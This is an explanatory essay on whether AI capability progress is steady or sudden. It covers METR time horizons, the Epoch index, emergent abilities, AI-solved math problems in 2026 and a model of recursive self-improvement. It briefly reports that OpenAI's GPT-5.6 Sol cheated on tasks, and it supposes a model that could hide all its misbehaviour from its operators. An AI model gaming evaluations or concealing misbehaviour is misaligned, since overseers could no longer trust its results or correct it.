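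The equation contains no dates, so it doesn't force progress to look smooth. Even so, the ability of the best models rose along a fairly straight line, by 0.55 units a year, which is roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. These abilities also predict METR's time horizons well. A gain of 0.55 multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6, according to the researchers' conversion formula. A straight line on this scale therefore means exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can do.

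The published Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with larger numbers. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, beating the previous high of 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

### How large a jump could anyone see?

At 14 points a year, Fable 5.2's gain of 5 points equals a little over four months of progress. The discontinuity is that figure minus the time between the two releases. If they were two months apart, Fable 5.2 was about two months ahead of schedule, and if they were more than about four months apart, it wasn't ahead at all. Fable 5.2 led the index for about a week before OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched it, as the blogger Zvi noted in *AI #195*.

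To meet AI Impacts' ten-year cutoff, a jump would have to be 140 points at once on the Epoch Capabilities Index, from 169 to 309. On METR's measure, the length of tasks a model can do would have to double about 17 times at once, which is ten years of progress at the old seven-month rate and a factor of about 145,000. By comparison, task length grew by a factor of 1,440 from the model behind the original ChatGPT, which managed 30-second tasks, to Claude Opus 4.6. A ten-year jump from Opus 4.6 would produce a model that could do tasks requiring more than 800 years of work from one person, and no existing test could measure that.

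The ten-year cutoff suits warships and bridges, whose records go back centuries. The time-horizon series starts only in 2019, so a ten-year jump would represent more years of progress than the whole record covers.

A standard of six months or a year would be more useful, but the result depends heavily on which trend is used. Claude Opus 4.6 doubled the horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. If horizons normally double every 196 days, Opus 4.6 was more than four months ahead of trend. If they double every 131 days, it was a little over two months ahead, and if they double every 89 days, less than one month ahead.

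It may also be a measurement error. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, or about 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artifact. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Part of the error comes from the choice of tasks, which all models share, so comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the separate intervals suggest. Still, noise in this range could hide a real jump of half a year or produce a false one.

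Small jumps can still upset expert forecasts. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of 15 hours or less. Less than two months later, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative.

### Evidence that progress has sped up

The measures show changes in the rate of progress more clearly than jumps. Ho and colleagues looked for the date at which a change in slope would best fit their data, and found April 2024. The best models gained 0.35 units a year before then and 0.69 afterwards, 1.95 times as much. METR's early figures had also suggested that progress sped up in 2024, with the doubling time falling from seven months to four.

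Reasoning models are the usual explanation for the acceleration. Every model that raised the frontier on Ho and colleagues' scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and a forecast made in September 2024 by extending the earlier trend would have underestimated the next year's progress. But the best fit to the data puts the start of the acceleration several months before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Either something else had already begun to speed up progress, or the data are too sparse to date the change precisely.

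The test for bends also often gives false positives. When Ho and colleagues ran it on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38 percent of the time on average. They had set the threshold at a doubling of the slope, and the real data fell just short. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study.

METR's unit of measurement creates another difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models went from about 4 minutes to 40 between GPT-4 and o1, so some of the acceleration around 2024 may come from the unit. The unit can't explain all of it, because Ho and colleagues found a similar acceleration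 without using human completion times.

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that METR's horizons had historically doubled about every 210 days, then every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. He had thought that much larger training runs might bring an eight-hour horizon by that summer, but they had not, and he saw no very large jumps. He added that the 2025 figures would also fit a single bump when o3 came out, followed by progress close to the old rate.

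Greenblatt expected a doubling time of around 170 days for the next two years. Starting from GPT-5's 3.6 hours, that gives about 7.5 hours by February 2026. Opus 4.6's estimate was higher, at 12 hours, but 7.5 hours is well inside the estimate's interval, so that result alone couldn't show he was wrong.

A one-time jump and a lasting speedup are hard to tell apart from only a few benchmark results. Suppose a new model comes out every four months and normally gains 5 points over the last, but one gains 10. That could be a single jump or the first sign that progress has doubled in speed. If the next two models gain 5 points each, it was a jump, and if they gain 10 each, progress has sped up. Finding out takes eight more months, unless someone can examine the developer's unreleased models.

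METR did that at Anthropic in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's scores on its own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the public models alone would have fitted a one-time step at Claude Mythos with no change in the rate. Three internal models ruled out that explanation. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says that all three were better than any public model and that together they formed a steeper line.

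This is the best evidence so far of a change in slope after 2024, though it comes from one company. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two of METR's warnings. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case some of the acceleration is a return to normal.

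### A breakthrough that fades

A steeper trend may not last. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that METR's data fit a slowdown about as well as endless exponential growth. In the paper's model, a language model's time horizon is its basic ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning. Each follows an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. On this account, basic ability was levelling off when developers added reasoning, which kept the time horizon rising.

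Suppose horizons would double every seven months anyway, and a breakthrough multiplies them by another 16 over two years and then has no further effect. Horizons would double about every 3.2 months during those two years, then every seven months again. Someone who measured only the two fast years might mistake that rate for a lasting trend.

Ge and colleagues estimated that basic ability passed its inflection point, after which growth slows, in November 2024, and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. When they fitted a single S-curve to the whole record, its inflection point fell in June 2025. This curve had much smaller errors than METR's exponential when measured in minutes, but METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which measures errors proportionally. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable.

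The single S-curve was out of date almost immediately. An S-curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point, which this one placed in mid-2025. The best models then had time horizons of one and a half to two hours, so the curve should level off at three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the data, had already reached nearly five hours on METR's original tasks in November 2025, and Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview went much further.

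The two-curve version is harder to judge because it predicted slower growth only after June 2026. Neither Fable 5.2's score nor METR's November update shows a slowdown yet. The broader argument is stronger. If exponential growth comes from successive breakthroughs that each lift the trend and then fade, it will continue only as long as new ones arrive. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts less weight on breakthroughs, saying that ideas like the transformer arrive years apart and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

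The reasoning breakthrough is relevant to the dispute about leaps whichever forecast is right. It was the kind of event that people who expect discontinuities have in mind, a new idea with a large effect, but that effect still took more than a year to build up.

### What the measures miss

When a model solves nearly every task in a test, its score can't show whether it is slightly or vastly better than the test requires. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, because just 5 of its 228 tasks took people that long. A model with a horizon of 1,600 hours would have solved much the same tasks as one with a horizon of 16. The test can therefore make a leap look like an ordinary step, and this is most likely to happen with the newest model. Longer tasks help, but as of January 2026 METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it listed as taking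 eight hours or more, and had estimated the length of the rest.

The Epoch index can err in the other direction. Ho and colleagues think the index overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any model has done well on them yet. The first model to do well may then look further ahead than it is, until other results correct the estimate.

METR doesn't measure every model either. In May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent releases without a time horizon. In June it could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on tasks. These gaps can leave several months between measured models, so a sudden gain in one week of training looks the same as a steady gain over the whole period. Finding a jump inside a developer before release would require scores from successive versions during training, but the public rarely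 sees those scores.

Averages hide jumps in particular skills. If an index were a simple average of 20 tests, and a new model went from 10 to 90 percent on one of them and stayed the same on the others, its average would rise by only 4 points. The jump would still matter a great deal to someone whose job depended on that skill or who feared its misuse. The Epoch index is more complicated than an average, but it also gives each model a single number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than expected from this number on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, a test involving images. The choice of tests also affects the result, since splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its influence without any change in the models.

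Both measures also favour work that a computer can mark. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If judgement is one of the weak skills that hold AI back, a sudden improvement in it could have large effects even if programming scores kept to their usual trend.

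METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use. Horizons also grew exponentially in these domains, but differed greatly in length. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark trends with data from OpenAI and Google and finds that, in ordinary work inside AI companies, models complete much shorter tasks than the extrapolations imply. At 80 percent success, the horizon for OpenAI's internal work also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. A jump on a benchmark could therefore be barely noticeable in everyday office work.

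### The Olympiad bet

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagreed about how AI progresses, tried to find a test result they would predict differently. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for the world's best secondary-school students, with six very hard problems worth 7 points each. In late 2021, with only their reputations at stake, they gave their odds that by 2025 an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal under its time limits. Christiano put the chance below 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent.

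AI reached gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, the last year that counted. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 of 42 points, earning a silver-medal result one point short of gold. Experts had to translate the problems into a formal language for them, and the systems needed days of computing. In July 2025, the company's Gemini Deep Think scored 35, an officially certified gold-medal score. It read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the human time limit.

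Yudkowsky won, but both men had thought gold unlikely. He gave it at least twice the probability that Christiano did, so the result should at least double the odds in his favour. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right on this question would now give Yudkowsky at least a two-in-three chance of being right.

Christiano had said beforehand that losing would make him think a hard takeoff more likely. The date AI reached gold is stronger evidence for a hard takeoff than the way it got there. A system had scored just below gold a year earlier, as the gradual view predicts, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported scores of 35 in the same month. But the 2025 model needed neither the translators nor the days of computing that the earlier system did, which is a bigger advance than the 7 extra points suggest. It was also a general language model that had overtaken systems specialised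 in mathematics.

The bet was about when AI would win gold, so it mainly tested each man's forecast of how fast AI would progress. Christiano could be wrong about the speed and still be right that a slightly weaker system would come first. To test that, they would have had to bet on how well the best AI would do the year before an AI won gold.

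## How steady improvement produces sudden abilities and results

A gold medal is all or nothing. The AI systems that came one point short of gold at the 2024 Olympiad would not have won Yudkowsky the bet. Many useful abilities are also all or nothing, so an AI system can improve steadily for years and then seem to acquire one suddenly.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

A language model's loss measures its error in predicting text. Scaling laws describe how the loss falls as developers use bigger models, more text and more computing power. Typically, each tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by about the same percentage. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, noted that such curves had held across a range of more than ten million to one. A developer can therefore train some small models and predict the loss of a much larger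 one. But the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and particular skills, such as adding numbers, do not always improve so smoothly.

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of exceptions. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, but the 13-billion-parameter version scored well above chance.

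Test scores that stay flat as models grow can mislead even experts. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested a different one. Google's PaLM, a larger model of much the same design, later beat chance on the same test.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the answers. If a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability *p*, it gets all five digits right with a probability of about *p*⁵. As the share of correct digits rises steadily from 50 to 90 percent, the share of correct sums goes from 3 to 59 percent. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct answers, its arithmetic improved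 smoothly instead of suddenly. Asking many more questions also made the improvement look smoother, because the small models got a few sums right, too few for a short test to detect.

More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model's top choice in a multiple-choice question is correct. Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this when they found, on six tasks, that small models were already assigning more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought scoring was an incomplete explanation, because it gave no way to predict when the scores would rise.

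Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the reply fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Giving partial credit is better for forecasting an ability, but it is often the wrong way to judge whether the ability is useful, since an accountant, for example, can't use a total with only four of its five digits correct.

### What newer experiments add

Most charts of emergence show a single training run at each model size, because large runs are expensive. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, instead trained small models hundreds of times from different random starting points. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, those that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and those that had not. As the models grew, the share of successful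 runs rose gradually, while the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

Suppose the chance of a successful run is 10 percent for a small model, 50 percent for a medium one and 90 percent for a large one. A developer who trains one of each has an 81 percent chance of seeing a clean switch from failure to success, either at the medium size or at the large one. A chart of those results would show a leap even though the chance of success had risen steadily.

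The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score, so the scoring rule did not create them. They also found a real threshold. The smallest models never succeeded, and successful runs appeared abruptly once the models had enough layers. But most runs did not succeed until the models were well past that threshold, so the size at which an ability shows up on an ordinary chart may be much larger than the size it requires.

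They found a similar split when they partly reset a small language model 80 times and retrained it on news articles mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 5 percent of the mix, most runs scored near zero. At 10 percent the runs split into two groups, and above 20 percent every run did about as well as guessing or better. Much of what the successful runs had learned was to answer in the required format, so a dramatic jump in a score can reflect a fairly trivial skill.

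*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside small language models, using versions saved at many points in training. When a model had to continue a repeated series of numbers, the probability it gave to the right number stayed tiny for a long time, then rose sharply between one saved version and the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain this jump.

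The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a model uses to predict the next one. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version showed most of the improvement. Models learned the task at different times in different training runs, and some small models never learned it. Larger models learned it earlier on average and more reliably.

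An abrupt change can still be predictable. *Predicting the Emergence of* *Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* studies the parts of a model that copy patterns from earlier in a text, which also appear suddenly. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula for the number of training updates before they appear:

updates = *e*^α × *B*^β × *C*^γ

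where *B* is the number of passages the model sees in each update and *C* is the length of each passage. The fitted values of β and γ are about −0.47 and −0.59, so doubling both *B* and *C* roughly halves the wait. The formula accounts for about 97 percent of the variation among the training set-ups tested.

Useful skills are harder to forecast. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18, or 39 percent. Some of the other 28 showed sudden leaps, but on others larger models did worse, or the scores were noisy or had no trend. Details of the set-up also mattered, since one common-sense test gave an erratic curve in one study and a clean one in another.

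Training data may explain some of these differences. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that models trained on the same mix of data have similar abilities when they have the same loss, even if their designs differ. Loss still does not always predict ability. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) lists many attempts to forecast performance on particular tasks and concludes that doing so reliably remains a challenge.

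*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, judges that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily. It adds that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are, and that it is not yet clear whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. For example, models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. A chart of model size would not have predicted this leap, because it came from a new way of using the models.

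### Fifty steps in a row

The calculation for a five-digit sum applies to any task with many steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and any mistake makes the whole task fail, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*.

| Reliability per step | 10-step task | 50-step task | 500-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34.9% | 0.5% | almost never |
| 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% | almost never |
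| 98% | 81.7% | 36.4% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 60.6% |

People who expect gradual progress can point out that only the final result in the table jumps. Reliability rises steadily, results on the shorter tasks provide early warning, and anyone who measured single steps could forecast success on the longer tasks. People who expect leaps can answer that customers pay for finished work. A company that needed the 500-step task would get almost nothing from a model that was 98 percent reliable per step, while a model that was 99.9 percent reliable would usually finish it.

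Going from 90 to 99 percent reliability is also a bigger improvement than it sounds, because it means making a tenth as many mistakes. How sudden the result looks depends on how fast the error rate falls. Suppose a model starts at 95 percent reliability and its error rate halves every year. Its success rate on the 50-step task will rise gradually, from 8 percent to 28, 53 and 73 percent over three years. If the error rate halves every two months, the same rise will take six months.

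Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation around to find the longest task that a model can complete with a given chance of success *s*:

length = ln *s* / ln *p*

A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time has an even chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. At 99 percent reliability the length rises to about 69 steps, and at 99.9 percent to about 693. Scores on short questions can therefore seem to be levelling off while the length of task a model can do is still growing exponentially, as METR's time horizons have done.

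Real models do not fit the formula exactly, because it assumes that every step is equally reliable and that a model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a list of words, each with a number, then naming one word per turn and asking for a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below half within 15 turns. Models made more errors when they could see their own earlier ones. Letting models reason before answering fixed this, but making them bigger did not.

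Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps without reasoning, while the reasoning model R1 managed more than 100. A single new method can move a model far down the table at once. If a model that is 90 percent reliable at each step learns to catch and fix nine out of ten of its mistakes, its reliability rises to 99 percent and its success rate on the 50-step task rises from 0.5 to 60.5 percent.

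### A run of famous problems

In 2026, AI went from solving hardly any well-known open problems in mathematics to solving hundreds. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes the results from May to November. Fortune (2026) covered the July result, and Quanta Magazine covered one of the August results.

| Date in 2026 | Result | Source of the result |
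|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Disproof of the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart | OpenAI |
| July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra | Levent Alpöge, with Anthropic's Claude |
| 23 August | Proof that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, a long-standing question in geometry | Alpöge, with Claude |
| 8 September | Proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid | OpenAI |
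| October | 706 results released at once | OpenAI |
| 20 November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, with Claude |

Steady progress could produce a sudden run of solutions to open mathematics problems, because an open problem is either solved or not, and mathematicians have already solved the easier ones. If they have solved every problem up to difficulty 100, and there are 50 unsolved problems at each point above that, an AI system whose ability rises from 80 to 90 to 100 over two years would solve nothing new. When its ability reached 110 a year later, it would solve 500 problems. Tests with known answers, such as Olympiad questions, would have shown the rise much earlier.

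A company could also get a sudden result from an unchanged model by running it far more often. If a system has a one-in-10,000 chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, 10,000 independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one proof. Repeated attempts work especially well in mathematics, where a program such as Lean can check each step of a formal proof and reject the failures.

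### Threshold or true jump?

If ability rose steadily, AI should have solved smaller problems before larger ones, and it mostly did. After an AI found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg said that this was not nearly as big a deal as a proof of the conjecture would have been, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. By September, OpenAI's Astra had produced results in six fields, including coding theory and cryptography, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). Yudkowsky, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, said that AI might earlier have been solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but that this was no longer a good explanation because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign.

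The partial result on the Riemann hypothesis is harder to interpret, because it was a sign of growing mathematical ability but not a step toward a proof. The hypothesis says that certain points, the non-trivial zeros of a function connected with prime numbers, all lie on one line. In August an unreleased version of Claude raised the proportion of these zeros proven to be on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) said the company did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof. TechSpot reported that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard saw "no pathway" from them to the hypothesis itself. Even a proportion of 100 percent would allow exceptions, if they were rare enough.

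A closer precursor came on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that confines all the zeros to a narrower band around the line. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* calls it an important stepping stone. The full proof came 45 days later, but Jonathan Keating, another Oxford mathematician, still called it a "very big leap forward" and several orders of magnitude more shocking than the earlier one.

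Although the public saw only the finished result, Alpöge spent about six weeks working on it with Claude, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) describes his timeline of mathematical steps through October and November, which ended on 16 November with a proof of a more general hypothesis.

Developers also greatly increased their effort. For the August result, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed, then coordinated about 60 copies of itself, producing 31 million tokens in all. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes proof, which produced about 130 billion tokens, or about 4,200 times as many as the August result. The comparison is rough because the two efforts used different models on different problems,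 but some of the apparent leap must have come from running more agents for longer.

Some of the apparent suddenness also came from people noticing late. Gusev and Bernal Neira told groups of agents to make progress in several scientific fields, gave them no ideas, and got more research than they could review. Some of that research came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been on the market for almost two months. They conclude that models could do this kind of work before anyone noticed. OpenAI's 706 results are a similar case, because the company released them together and the release date doesn't show when it obtained each one. OpenAI had already said in September that its model had solved more than 100 problems whose solutions it had not yet published.

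Forecasts are the best evidence for a true jump. Understanding AI reports that professional-grade forecasters had seen a 10 percent chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the million-dollar Millennium problems by the end of the year. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* says that some forecasters had expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035. In October, the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that people and AI might prove it together by 2050. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* had said the hypothesis was no closer to being solved.

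The proof came 9 to 24 years earlier than those forecasts predicted, but that gap does not measure a discontinuity, because nobody had a trend line for the Riemann hypothesis, only a sense of how hard it was for people. The forecasts show that public knowledge jumped. They would be stronger evidence of a jump in capability if the forecasters had extrapolated AI's progress in mathematics and still expected a long wait.

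Most of this evidence fits a steady but very fast rise in ability, together with much greater effort. The step from the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to the full one is the most likely exception. Anthropic could settle the matter by giving earlier versions of Claude the same problem, the same guidance from Alpöge and the same amount of computing power. If each version got a little further than the one before, the rise was gradual. If the earlier versions made no progress and only the last one finished the proof, that would be much better evidence of a jump. Public benchmark indices can't replace this test, partly because Alpöge used a version of Claude that Anthropic had not released.

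### Lines worth paying to cross

A technology's value can jump even when its performance improves steadily. AI Impacts gives the example of boats that slowly improve until one more small improvement lets them reach the next island. By the same argument, a slightly better AI system might suddenly be worth far more, or be able to take control of something that its predecessors could not.

AI Impacts replies that people will spend more to cross a valuable threshold if they can see it ahead, so performance may jump while value for money improves gradually. Suppose a gun is a hundred times more useful if its bullets travel just over 500 metres per second, and the best existing guns manage 100. Manufacturers will be willing to pay up to almost a hundred times more to make a gun that reaches that speed. Bullet speed may then leap from 100 to 500 metres per second, but value for money hardly jumps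 because the better gun also costs much more.

AI companies' spending on mathematics fits this account. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, calculated that the tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted alongside Navier–Stokes would have cost a customer about $15 million. OpenAI's own costs were probably much lower. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* cites estimates that AI companies are spending tens of millions of dollars on computing for such problems. Each Millennium problem's prize is only $1 million, and OpenAI has said it will not claim the one for Navier–Stokes, so the companies evidently value solving them for other reasons.

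High costs delay the jump in value but do not prevent it for long. If costs fall fourfold each year, as estimated, something that costs a hundred times too much will become affordable in a little over three years. Value for money would then rise over those years rather than on the day of the breakthrough.

A related argument is that human ability is the important threshold, because a machine slightly worse than people might be worth little and one slightly better might replace them. AI Impacts answers that people differ widely in skill, and that a machine will overtake them at different times on different tasks. This answer works well for most jobs, where a machine can compete with the weakest workers first, but poorly for mathematical research. A theorem is new only if nobody has proved it before, so a machine has to do something that even the best mathematicians have not.

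AI Impacts' reply also assumes that somebody wants to cross the line and knows where it is. No company is trying to build a model that can hide all its misbehaviour from its operators. If a model gained that ability as a by-product of general improvement, nobody would have paid extra for it, so a high price would not have made the change less sudden.

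## Whether AI that does AI research would turn steady progress into a leap

AI researchers use AI in their own work, so each better model can help them build the next one sooner. If AI systems took over that work entirely, and each one designed and trained a more capable successor that did the same, the result would be recursive self-improvement. Paul Christiano expects each advance to follow a slightly smaller one, but he also thinks superintelligence could be a year away, mainly because AI is doing a growing share of AI research.

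Strictly speaking, AI Impacts does not count such a loop as a discontinuity, but the two may be hard to tell apart if the loop's steps get shorter quickly enough.

### A model of the loop

The model tracks software efficiency, which is how much an AI system can do with a fixed amount of computing power. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort (all the research ever done in the field) doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling cumulative effort makes the software four times as efficient.

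Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. A doubling of efficiency then has two opposite effects on the next doubling:

1. Good ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before.
2. The same computers now do twice as much research per month.
3. So each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the one before.

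If the first doubling takes six months, the model gives these results:

| *r* | First four doublings, in months | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48 | Progress keeps slowing down |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | The pace stays constant |
| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 | All later doublings fit within about 55 months of the start |
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | All later doublings fit within about 20 months of the start |

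The last two rows describe endless doublings in a finite time, which no real process could achieve, and software would reach some limit first. But the table shows why so much of the debate is about whether *r* is above or below 1. If *r* is below 1, progress would slow down even if AI did all AI research, unless developers kept adding computers.

In the model, a loop could also look like a jump from outside. Suppose *r* is 2 and a company releases one model after the first doubling and another after the sixth, just under 12 months later. The public sees five doublings in a year. At the original rate of one every six months, these would have taken 30 months, so the formula for discontinuities gives a jump of 18 months. The company's researchers see progress speed up gradually, with each doubling taking about 70 percent as long as the previous one.

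Estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI estimated it at about 1.4 for image-recognition software and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. At 0.8, each doubling would take 19 percent longer than the last. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central estimate of 1.2 for AI research as a whole, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They gave about a 60 percent chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten.

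That range is too wide to settle much. At the low end, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, and at the high end, the whole series fits into 15 months. In the historical data, computing power also grew along with research effort. If many of the gains came from innovations that work well only in large training runs, as MIT FutureTech found, then research accounts for less of the progress, and the true *r* for a company with a fixed stock of computers would be lower than estimated from those data.

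### What the model leaves out

Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and AIs doing research would too. Suppose, for illustration, that research depends equally on thinking and on computing power for experiments, so that twice as much thinking yields only 1.4 times as much research. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 0.5) times as long as the last. With an *r* of 2, all doublings take the same time, and with an *r* of 1.2, each takes 26 percent longer than the one before. A shortage of computing power could therefore make progress slow down when it would otherwise have sped up, even if research were just as fruitful.

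One reply is that more efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Another is that a good researcher needs fewer experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a study of experimental judgement, measured this directly by giving eight open-ended AI research tasks to AI models and 24 human experts. The same coding agent ran all the experiments, so the results depended on how well each participant chose experiments and drew conclusions from them. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, and the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

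For a company short of computers, that is almost as good as having 2.3 times as many. The limit remains, since some questions need a large experiment however well someone chooses it, and people had already picked the eight tasks. But the usual version of the computing argument assumes that experiments need a fixed amount of computing, and *TasteVal* is fairly strong evidence that they do not.

Training takes time as well. If a large training run lasts three months, a company cannot train a new generation every two months, so the fourth doubling in the last row of the table would be too fast. Some gains need no new run, such as better tools for an existing model or cheaper ways to operate it. More efficient training also lets a company reach a given level sooner. Training time therefore probably slows the loop without stopping it, at least until the doublings become very short.

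The model also assumes that AI does everything. While people still do part of the work, their part limits the whole. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law:

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

where *f* is the share of the work that AI speeds up and *k* is how many times faster that share becomes. If writing code took half of researchers' time and AI made it eight times faster, research as a whole would go 1.8 times as fast. Instant coding would only double the pace.

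Anthropic has already run into this limit. When its engineers began producing far more code, reviewing it became the bottleneck, and its staff now come up with many more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that progress would keep accelerating even if its model Claude never learned to choose good research directions, because people could concentrate on choosing them, which is a single-digit percentage of the work. But by Amdahl's law, if people keep 5 percent of the work and do it no faster, research can speed up at most twentyfold. A speedup close to that would still mean about two decades of progress in a year.

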